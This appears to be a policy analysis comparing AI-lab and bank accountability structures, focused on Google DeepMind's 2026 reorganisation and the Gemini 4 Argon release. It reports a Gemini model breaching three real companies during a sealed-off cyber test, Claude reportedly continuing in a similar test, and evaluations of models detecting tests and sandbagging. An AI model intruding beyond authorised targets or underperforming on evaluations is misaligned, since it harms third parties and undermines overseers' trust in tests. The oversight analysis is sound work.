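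SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes its own ranking of companies' frameworks, which it updated in July 2026. The ranking isn't fully independent evidence, because the Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's research, though the Institute's own experts did the grading. The GovAI reviewer, who read version 3.1 but didn't score it, reached a similar view. Nobody outside Google DeepMind who has examined the question seems to have found out who can block a release.

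### The Gemini test of May 2026

A recent incident gives some idea of who is held responsible when something goes wrong. In May 2026, Irregular, an AI security testing company, was measuring how well a Gemini model could carry out cyber attacks on an invented company. Because of a mistake, the model could reach the real internet, and it entered the systems of three real businesses. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed this on 18 September. According to Google, the model stopped after identifying the businesses as real, and caused no damage.

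Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three businesses knew and that it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests. A named person therefore gave reasons in public, which is a part of accountability that outsiders seldom get from Google's councils. But Adkins was speaking for the company, which does not mean that she made its decisions. The press reports do not identify who approved the arrangements for the test, who was supposed to check that it was sealed off, or who decided what to do when Google found out, and they do not mention any of the laboratory's councils.

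The reports also leave it unclear how Google found out. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google said it detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July. Both may be true. It would be good to know whether Google's own monitoring worked or Google depended on the contractor to disclose the incidents.

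Thompson's advice to describe an outcome as specifically as possible helps identify who is responsible. "The Gemini incident" has many causes, and the contractor and the laboratory can each blame the other. The failure to seal off the test is narrower, and Irregular has already attributed part of it to human error on its side. Google's silence until September is narrower still. Google decided that it did not have to disclose the incident, because the model had stopped, and confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Irregular had no part in that decision, as far as anyone knows, and probably only a few people at Google did.

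Someone at Google also decided that the behaviour was not misalignment. There is a decent case for this, since the model apparently mistook real targets for permitted ones and then stopped, whereas Anthropic's Claude reportedly carried on in a similar test. But under version 3.1, staff who assess a model in the misalignment domain may consider how often related events have happened before. If an incident isn't classified as misalignment, later reviewers may give it less weight or never hear of it. Google has not said publicly whether the governance function saw the incident or agreed with the classification.

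A company can have legitimate reasons not to name individuals after a mistake. Staff report problems more readily if they don't expect punishment, and looking for culprits can distract from fixing the problem. The 9/11 Commission deliberately chose not to name individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks the commission gave up a lot to stay united, because a report that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for the next people who have to make such decisions.

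Google could have avoided most of this difficulty by stating which post was responsible for supervising outside tests, without blaming whoever held it. The holder may have changed during the roughly seven weeks between Irregular's message and Google's confirmation, when the laboratory's chief executive changed roles and the responsibility team moved to another division.

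## What changes when one person is named as responsible

Anthropic has had such a post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, since it published its first safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI divides similar work among an advisory group, its leadership and a board committee, and also employs a head of preparedness, who leads the team that studies severe risks. British banks have had to assign particular duties to named senior managers since 2016. The useful questions in each case are what happened when the holder changed and whether outsiders could tell who had decided.

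### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, gives the officer six main duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles reports of violations. The officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. The Framework does not identify who does this at Google DeepMind.

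Specialists at Anthropic periodically draft a Risk Report on its models, and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The officer and the chief executive then together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the reviewers' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports also explain why the company chose to continue. A later officer can therefore read the reasons for earlier decisions as well as their results.

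The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind's staff may use the same argument when they estimate residual risk, but the Framework does not require them to refer such cases to anyone more senior.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The central arrangement seems to have survived the revisions, since *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the same joint decision and the same extra approval in late October.

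The post is known to have changed hands once, in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, so Kaplan could ask him why he had accepted a particular test. There was no public gap between them. This was about as easy as a succession can be, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if an officer resigned in protest and took half the staff along.

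Anthropic also changed the rules in the same month. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that one round of tests under the first version finished three days late, and says that version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six. If Anthropic's reviews became stricter or looser in 2025, an outsider could not tell whether the new officer or the new rules caused the change.

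The rules have since changed more than the person holding the post. In version 2.0 the company kept its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0 it promises to delay only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so readers mostly have to trust the company. He also lists the chief science officer among the people with a veto under the new version, which suggests that Kaplan still held both posts.

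The standards therefore changed even though the same person stayed in charge. But outsiders know that Anthropic's chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and that the board approves them after consulting the trust. The August *Risk Report* (2026) begins by listing changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports. By contrast, nobody outside Google DeepMind knows who proposed dropping the names of its three councils.

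Anthropic has several checks on the officer. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not work under the officer, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed its own procedures. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

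The trust's main power is over the board. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it chooses. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

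An outsider can therefore name the two people who accepted the risk in a given report, which nobody can do for a Gemini model. It is less clear what happens when the two disagree, because the policy has them decide jointly without specifying whether either can refuse. Sharma thinks investors should ask how the company would settle a dispute among its managers, the board and the trust.

### OpenAI's advisers and its heads of preparedness

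OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google DeepMind's Framework, separates advising from deciding. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, studies the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

The first version, from December 2023, gave the advisory group's members one-year terms and let the leadership reappoint some of them to preserve experience. Google DeepMind has published nothing as definite about rotation on its Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC).

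The post of head of preparedness at OpenAI has been less stable. Aleksander Madry led the team from its creation in October 2023 until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to other research. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela followed him but had stepped back by the spring of 2025. The chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head in December 2025 and announced in February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro of Anthropic would take the job. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had no permanent head of preparedness for most of 2025.

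The reviews continued while the post was empty, which makes this a good example of a committee covering for a vacancy. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution, and added safeguards before releasing it. The company did not need a permanent head's signature because the advisory group still existed and the chief executive still had the authority to decide. Outsiders cannot judge whether the group did the work as well without a permanent head.

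In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its section on responsibility for risk assigns that responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU Code of Practice. The directors of the Irish company oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases.

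OpenAI states that a model "may be approved" if its residual risk is acceptable but doesn't specify who approves it, so a reader with only this document would be little better off than a reader of Google DeepMind's version 3.1. The company promises to document why it finds the risk acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding, using recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. This record would be very useful to a new member of the group, especially the second part, because it would show which old decisions need another look.

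OpenAI is more specific about changes to the document. The advisory group, the head of preparedness, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership can all propose an update. The legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to the board's safety committee and the directors of the Irish company. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. The list gives posts instead of personal names, so it stays correct when someone leaves, and a journalist can usually find out who holds a post.

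OpenAI is therefore a mixed case. The chief executive makes the final decision unless he delegates it, so outsiders know whom to hold responsible for a bad release. But he also has to raise money, sell products and keep up with competitors, and outsiders may not know whether his own experts warned him against the release.

### Senior managers in British banks

British law on bankers was a response to the many-hands problem. After the 2008 financial crisis and a scandal in which bank staff manipulated the LIBOR interest rate, Parliament set up a commission on banking standards. In its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the commission found that top bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

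HBOS, a large bank that needed a public rescue in 2008, is an example of what the commission meant. By early 2013 the regulator had fined only one of the bank's senior executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. The commission agreed that he had done badly, but placed the main responsibility on the chairman and two successive chief executives. They and many others had approved a strategy of fast growth.

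The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, makes each senior manager agree to a written statement of responsibilities. The bank must also keep a map showing who holds each responsibility and how its managers and committees relate to each other. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that area. Under the duty of responsibility, it can then penalise that manager if it shows that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the post. An earlier plan would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped it before it took effect.

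Under these rules, a bank still has a board, a risk committee and an audit committee, and they still make many of the important decisions. But the chairs of the risk and audit committees are among the senior managers, so a named person is responsible for how each of those committees is run. A member who was outvoted can use the minutes to show they disagreed, and the manager who carried out the decision has to show that they did so with reasonable care.

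The regime also covers handovers. A bank has to take reasonable steps to give an incoming manager the information they need for the job, and many banks use written handover notes. The regulator must approve the new manager before they start. If someone leaves unexpectedly, another person can cover for up to twelve weeks without approval. In July 2025 the regulators proposed making that period more flexible, because banks sometimes needed longer to find a successor and get approval.

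The public learns less than the regulator does. Anyone can use the official register of financial firms to look up who holds a senior post at a bank, but the statements of responsibilities and the maps are not public. Under a similar arrangement for Gemini, a government official could trace a release to one manager, but journalists could only guess from job titles who was responsible.

#### Did it work?

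The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in December 2020. Most of the firms and managers it consulted said the regime had improved behaviour and clarified responsibilities. This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, because the regulator was evaluating its own rules by asking people it supervises, and it had no similar British banks without the regime for comparison. Managers may also find their duties clearer without making better decisions.

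In the regime's first seven years, the regulators seem to have fined only two senior managers at banks for breaking its conduct rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Staley had made the attempt himself, so the regulators hardly needed a map of responsibilities to establish who was responsible.

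The second case, against Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, is more relevant. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. TSB's board had also been involved in the decision to go ahead, and another company had built and run the system. In 2023 the regulator fined Abarca about £82,000 because he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready. He had left the bank by then but was still held responsible.

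The case took five years, and the fine was far smaller than the £48.65 million that TSB had to pay. But the regulators could identify the person responsible for checking a contractor's work. The public still does not know who at Google had that responsibility in the Gemini test of May 2026.

Few fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find cases hard to prove, and the number of fines alone cannot show which. Interviews with managers are probably better evidence that they have become more careful, and the five years it took to fine Abarca are probably better evidence that cases are hard to prove.

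### What naming one person costs

The most obvious drawback is that the post can fall vacant. If a release needs one person's signature and that person leaves, the company must stop, wait or let someone else sign. OpenAI's gap in 2025 shows that such posts can stay empty for many months, even at a company with plenty of money and many good candidates. Anthropic promises to keep its post in existence, but the policy's governance section doesn't set a deadline for filling it or provide for a deputy.

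A deputy would substantially reduce the risk of losing everyone who can do the job. In the earlier illustration, where each person has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both an officer and a deputy leave is 4%. Adding a 10% yearly chance of a shock that removes everyone raises this to 13.6%, slightly higher than the 11.8% chance that a committee of nine loses its quorum of five under the same conditions. Requiring two signatures would increase the risk of disruption. If the chief executive and the officer must both sign and neither has a substitute, there is a 36% chance each year that at least one of them leaves, even without such a shock.

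The pressure on the person named is harder to measure. When Altman advertised for a head of preparedness, he warned applicants that the job would be stressful. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, imagines a launch that is running late after the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved the computing power. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief can see the missing revenue. A committee member can share the blame with colleagues, but a sole officer has to tell everyone personally that they will miss their targets.

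Sharma suggests that the board should find out what a 90-day delay would cost before it approves a launch. The officer could then refuse the launch without causing a financial crisis. He also wants anyone who overrides a pause to be named, with their reasons, before the release goes out. Both ideas remove some of the pressure on the officer, because the company has already accepted that a delay may happen and someone else has to take responsibility for overriding a pause.

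Anthropic's share sale may soon test this. The company warns investors in its filing that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities, even at a cost to shareholders, but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down how much it would give up for safety. Neither the warning nor his reading is evidence of how an officer would behave a week before a large launch.

One officer is also easier to capture than a committee. Anthropic's choice of co-founders for the role reduces this risk in one way and increases it in another. Kaplan helped found the company and belongs to the group with 50.1% of the general votes, so a chief executive would find it awkward to push him out. But he has also worked with that chief executive for years and presumably has a large financial stake in the company, so he may already agree with the chief executive on most things.

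The evidence for excessive caution is weaker than the evidence for the other drawbacks. British managers must be able to show that they took reasonable steps, which gives them a reason to document everything and ask for extra reports. In July 2025 the government said it wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden. That is decent evidence of too much paperwork, but not that banks turned down good business out of fear. A company may also want some extra caution from a safety officer.

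Blame can also fall on the wrong person, or on only one of several responsible people, as it did with Cummings at HBOS. If an AI company gives an officer the duty but lets the chief executive overrule them, the officer may be the one who resigns after an accident while the chief executive who made the decision stays. A record of who overruled whom would protect the officer better than a grand job title.

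### Adding a name to a committee

Google DeepMind differs from these organisations only by degree, because none of them relies on one person alone. It too has councils, staff who prepare papers and executives above them. The others have published more about which post has final responsibility.

| Organisation | Who reviews | Who decides or answers | When a holder changes | What outsiders can learn |
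|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists and separate reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust as well in some cases | Kaplan followed McCandlish in 2024 without a public gap | Who made the decision, but not how they would settle a disagreement |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate; a board committee can reverse the decision | The advisory group continued while the head of preparedness's post was apparently empty | Which body advises and which decides, but not always what the advice was |
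| British banks | Board and management committees | A named senior manager answers for each area | The bank must pass on information, and the regulator approves the successor | Regulators see the full map; the public sees who holds senior posts |
| Google DeepMind | RSC, AGI Safety Council and staff | Launch Review forum and an unnamed governance function | The published rules do not cover it | Three council leaders, but not who accepts the remaining risk |

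How the named person's decision is combined with the committee's makes a large difference. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that each reviewer has only a 20% chance of approving a doubtful model, and that an executive can replace one person with someone who always says yes. In the table below, the committee has nine members and decides by majority, and everyone judges independently. The last column gives the chance of approval for a better model, which each person has an 80% chance of approving.

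| Design | Doubtful model approved | After the executive replaces one person | Better model approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides alone | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Committee decides alone | 2.0% | 5.6% | 98.0% |
| Committee advises, officer decides | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Committee and officer must both approve | 0.4% | 2.0% | 78.4% |

In the last two rows, the executive replaces the officer. The third row assumes that the new officer ignores the committee's advice. That is too pessimistic, because most people would hesitate to approve a model that nine colleagues had rejected. Even so, an advisory committee cannot stop a compliant officer who is willing to face the criticism. If the officer and the committee must both approve, installing a compliant officer raises the chance only from 0.4% to 2%, and outsiders still have one person to question about every release.

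However, the officer and the committee together would turn down more than a fifth of the better models, compared with 2% for the committee alone. In practice the two would read the same papers and often agree, so they would turn down fewer good models than this but also catch fewer dangerous ones.

Google DeepMind could try the fourth design without dissolving a council. The RSC could keep reviewing models, and its consent could become a condition of release. One executive would sign the judgement on residual risk. A deputy would attend the same meetings and could sign if the executive's post were empty. The company would publish which two posts hold these duties and keep each signed judgement with the reasons for it. A new holder of either post would receive those files on the first day, as a new senior manager at a British bank should.

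The company would still have to decide who may remove the officer. A British bank needs the regulator's approval before it gives a senior manager's post to someone new, which makes it harder to replace a stubborn manager with an obliging one. AI companies have no such outside check. Anthropic comes closest, because its trust can choose most of the directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose two members are publicly known. But the governance section of Anthropic's policy does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer.

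## The 2026 change of leadership and the move of the responsibility team

Over about four weeks in August and September 2026, Google replaced the head of Google DeepMind and moved the people who test its models for severe risks to another division. Google announced no change to the laboratory's councils, but the staff who produce much of the councils' evidence now report to managers outside the laboratory.

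### A new head for the laboratory

On 5 August Pichai told employees that Hassabis would stop being chief executive and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, would run the laboratory as senior vice president and report to Pichai. In the memos Google published that day, Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and tools for outside developers.

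The handover was probably more gradual than it looked. Kavukcuoglu had worked at the laboratory for 13 years, and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with him and his colleagues "for a while". *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer who said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Hassabis is also staying in London as an adviser, so his successor can ask him why he accepted a particular risk.

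Pichai and Hassabis both describe the chair's role in Gemini as advisory. Neither mentions a power to stop a release or says who will take over any role Hassabis had in approving releases.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time after 27 years. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and that Alphabet invested in it. A Google spokesperson said Hassabis's and Dean's moves were not connected, according to *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026). That may well be true, but an organisation that loses several experienced people in one day has the same gaps to fill whether or not their departures were connected.

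None of the four who left is a publicly known member of a safety council, but Dean mattered in a less formal way. Alex Turner, who had worked on the laboratory's AI safety team for more than two years, spent months arguing inside the company against the April 2026 deal letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. He tried without success to win Dean as an ally, and resigned in June. Staff who disagree with a decision need senior people they can take it to, and outsiders cannot identify these people from an organisation chart.

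Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had already left for OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who helped invent AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic the same week. The employees who spoke to Nolan attributed such departures to rivals' offers, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting shares in a laboratory before it went public. Because each of these reasons applies to many people at once, the 2026 departures from Google DeepMind looked more like a common shock than a series of separate decisions.

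#### Did the laboratory lose independence?

Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the lack of a new chief executive meant Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Three anonymous engineers are a tiny sample of about 6,000 employees, and the spokesperson had an obvious interest in reassuring people. The formal change is also smaller than it sounds, because Pichai already ran the company that owned the laboratory.

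There is clearer evidence of the pressure on the new head. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and had still not released it in August, while competitors had moved ahead. Pichai wrote in his memo that the laboratory had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". The engineers blamed the delay on Google's neglect of coding abilities, and nothing suggests that a safety review caused it. Still, a reviewer who wanted to hold back the next model would have been asking an executive whose most urgent task was to catch up to accept more delay.

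### The responsibility team changes division

Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Google planned the move for early September. The reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing it, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The team tests models for weapons risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

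King told staff that the team would keep its computing resources and headcount, according to the Russian report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. Google said the move would bring its responsibility teams closer together so that they could better shape safety across its models and products.

Some staff objected, telling managers that the team would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini developers were building. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the whistleblower support organisation Blueprint for Free Speech, describes the same worries, and DIGITIMES adds that employees feared the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Both accounts are short and seem to depend largely on the Journal's reporting, so their agreement does not make the claims much more certain. They also describe fears from before the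 move, when nobody could yet know how it would work.

According to Drecksler, some members asked to join research groups that were staying in the laboratory, and Google refused. The refusals may have helped continuity, since a team that loses a third of its experts in a move is left with gaps in its knowledge. But people moved against their wishes may look for other jobs, and experts in biological risk are hard to replace.

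Google had given the opposite reason for an earlier move. In April 2024 it transferred the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). Less than two and a half years later, it moved a responsibility team away from the developers. The two decisions are not strictly contradictory. They probably concerned different groups, and in 2024 Google was also gathering other responsibility teams in a central Trust and Safety organisation. Google may have come to value coordination among safety staff more than closeness to the developers, but it has not said what changed its mind.

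### Distance from the product and closeness to lobbying

Whether the team became more or less independent depends on whose influence is the concern. In a hypothetical case, a tester finds four days before a launch that a Gemini model gives better help with a toxin than anyone expected.

In the old arrangement, she and the developers worked for the same head, who wanted the launch to go ahead and had some say over her team's budget and her manager's career. She might have softened her report without being asked. But she also knew the developers. One of them might have mentioned over lunch that the model had had more training the week before, and she would have known to rerun the test.

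After the move, the head of the laboratory can no longer decide what happens to the responsibility team, and the managers above the team's leader do not miss a target if the launch slips. This is the best argument for the new arrangement, and companies usually keep internal auditors out of the departments they audit for the same reason. The argument is stronger because Kavukcuoglu is responsible for both the model and the app that needs it.

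But her new division also has a stake in the result. A finding that Gemini helps with toxins would be inconvenient for its staff, who may be telling a legislature that same week that Google's own safeguards are good enough and a stricter law is unnecessary. They may also be used to choosing their words carefully. The pressure would probably affect whether the company releases the model less than how it describes the model's risks, in public and perhaps also in the papers for the councils.

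Policy staff also have reasons to want accurate tests. They must face regulators after an accident, and California can fine a developer for misleading statements about how it applies its framework. It is in their own interest to learn about a toxin risk before a launch rather than after it.

I would not expect King's assurances to settle the matter, since they concern people and computing power.

 

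They do not cover early access to unfinished models, notice of new training runs, or the right to send results to the councils unedited. Access is the most important of these because staff need to know what the developers have changed to judge well whether a new version of a model needs another full assessment. If the team has a firm right to that information, the move may have made its work more independent with few drawbacks. If it depends on the developers' goodwill, the tester in the example is less likely to find problems, even though she is freer to report them.

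### The review system before and after

Most of the known changes concern reporting lines. The table compares the position before August 2026 with the position that autumn.

| Part of the system | Before August 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the unit whose models are reviewed | Hassabis, chief executive | Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Changed |
| RSC co-chair Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer of the laboratory | No new post announced in August; the laboratory has a new head | Seat unknown; head of unit changed |
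| RSC co-chair Helen King | Vice president for responsibility, inside the laboratory | Her team belongs to global affairs | Seat unknown; team's division changed |
| Leader of the AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | No successor announced in August | Probably unchanged |
| Launch Review forum | Chair and members not public | Chair and members not public | Unknown |
| Evaluation staff | Responsibility team inside the laboratory | Same team in global affairs, with a promise to keep its headcount and computing resources | Changed |
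| Governance function | Not identified | Not identified | Unknown |
| Written rules | Version 3.1 of the Framework | Version 3.1 still the newest on 23 September | Unchanged at that date |

Google DeepMind's page naming Ibrahim and King as the RSC's co-chairs dates from March 2026, before either change. If both are still co-chairs, the council now has one chair in the laboratory and one whose team is in another division. An executive who wanted to replace both could no longer do so by reorganising the laboratory alone, and would probably need Pichai's support.

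The earlier illustration of common shocks can be used to estimate roughly the effect of putting the two chairs in separate divisions. Each chair again has a 20% chance of leaving in an ordinary year, and a reorganisation that removes everyone in a division has a 10% chance of happening. If both chairs are in the same division, the chance that both leave within a year is 13.6%, as it was for an officer and a deputy. If they are in separate divisions that face separate shocks, each has a 28% chance of leaving, and the chance that both leave is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 7.8%. However, the council loses at least one chair slightly more often, in about 48% of years instead of 42%. A reorganisation of the whole company would still affect both.

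Pichai and Hassabis did not mention Legg or the AGI Safety Council in their memos, so he probably still leads it.

Outsiders cannot tell how the change of leadership on 5 August affected the Launch Review forum, because they do not know what role Hassabis had in it. If he chaired the forum or had the final say on its decisions, the most important position in the system passed to someone else that day. Otherwise, the forum's membership may have stayed the same. The same uncertainty applies to the governance function.

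The two events also differ from the departures covered in most research on turnover. The 90 members of the responsibility team kept their knowledge when they moved, and the former head of the laboratory is still available for questions. The information people receive and the authority they have may have changed, but a list of who stayed and who left would not show that.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, about four weeks after the planned move. It was the first new flagship model since then, although the card for the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash is dated 2 September. The Engadget article *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* infers that Google had dropped plans to release Gemini 3.5 Pro and concentrated on Argon instead.

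At first only trusted cyber defenders could use Argon, through Google's Fairwind Program for governments and selected partners. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, and that paying developers and subscribers would come next. The defenders got a less restricted model than later users would. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that Google would release Argon to them and to its own teams "without cyber guardrails". Safety in such a release depends heavily on who gets access, because the model will not refuse dangerous requests.

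Version 3.1 of the Framework allows Google to waive the full assessment for small private releases. Google may have done so for the Fairwind release, or its staff may have finished the assessment before the release. The Framework does not require a finding on misuse risk for internal use, so Google's own teams could use the unguarded model without one.

#### Timing

Google published a Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, alongside the model card. Argon's documents seem to have come later in the release process. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's card 13 October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its safety work, came out the same day. By then, the first outside users had apparently had the model for up to two weeks.

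The page lists the card as "updated", so an earlier version may have existed, and Google may have given its partners private documents. If most customers got access only on or after 13 October, the public had the safety results by the time they mattered to ordinary users. That would be better than in 2025, when, as Fortune reported, anyone could try Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google published its card.

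#### Scope

The documents are much more extensive. Argon's model card has 14 pages and its safety report 217, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dealt with misalignment only in an exploratory way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control. Google also describes how it monitors the model after launch, how well its safeguards resist attack, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them.

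Argon's report is good evidence that staff kept applying the same rules after the move. They assessed tracked capability levels for weapons and loss of control, but only critical levels for cyber attacks and manipulation, as version 3.1 prescribes.

The report also shows how much the rules leave to judgement. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The Framework gives no figure for what counts as significant, so someone has to decide, and an outsider cannot tell whether the same people decided it for Gemini 3 Pro.

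Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but found much of it frustrating because he often could not tell what the scores meant. He also thought Google had chosen its comparisons so that Argon always won, sometimes against Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes against Gemini 3.1 Pro. One might expect this if people with a background in public policy had helped edit the report, but one might also expect it from any company with a product to sell. Mowshowitz noted that many of his comments apply to other laboratories too.

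#### Approver

Kavukcuoglu signed the announcement of 30 September, and Dragan and Popa signed the safety post. Their signatures do not show that they approved Argon's release, and the Framework did not require Google to name an approver for either Argon or Gemini 3 Pro.

The missing name may matter more for Argon than for Gemini 3 Pro, which had not needed the governance function's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. If any of these was a tracked or critical level and Google treated the model as having reached it, the governance function had to find the remaining risk acceptable before the release. In that case, Argon may have been the first flagship to need that decision, and someone would have made it within weeks of the reorganisation.

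| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of safety documents | Framework report in November 2025, alongside the model card | Announcement on 30 September 2026; model card dated 13 October |
| Scope | Four domains, with an exploratory approach to misalignment | The same main dangers, with tracked levels and a full chapter on loss of control |
| Rules applied | Version 3.0 | Consistent with version 3.1 |
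| Approver | No name required by the Framework | No name required by the Framework |

### What one release can show

Neither the late documents nor the long report can safely be attributed to the reorganisation. According to Nolan, Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by early August, so the responsibility team may have planned its tests, and even run some of them, while it was still part of the laboratory. A model that the team tests entirely from its new division would better show the effects of the move.

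Any one of several other changes could explain a longer report or a restricted release, even without the reorganisation. Argon was more capable than its predecessors, which gave Google more to test and more reason for caution. Version 3.1 had introduced tracked levels in April. In September Google had confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test, and the day before the announcement it had signed the White House accord on internal controls.

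Even without these complications, a single case is weak evidence. Of the two earlier flagships, Gemini 2.5 Pro had late documents and Gemini 3 Pro did not, so one might guess that half of all releases have them. Suppose the reorganisation either made no difference or raised the chance of late documents to three quarters, and that both seemed equally likely beforehand. One late release would raise the probability that the reorganisation made a difference from 50% to 60%. Passing 95% would take eight late releases in a row. At the recent rate of roughly one flagship every six months, that would take until about 2030.

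The other problem is that the new head and the new division arrived together. If reviews became more lenient from September 2026, either change could be the cause, and more releases would not show which. Comparing Google's documents with those of OpenAI and Anthropic over the same months would help a little, because those companies faced much of the same political pressure but did not go through this reorganisation. Google releases its smaller models more often, so they would provide more cases, though they are less likely to come near a dangerous level.

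The most useful evidence is in the company's internal files. Someone with access could compare, before and after the move, how often the testers learned of a training run too late, how long the councils had to read their results, and how many of their recommendations the launch forum rejected. These figures would fit naturally in the yearly assessment of whether Google follows the Framework.

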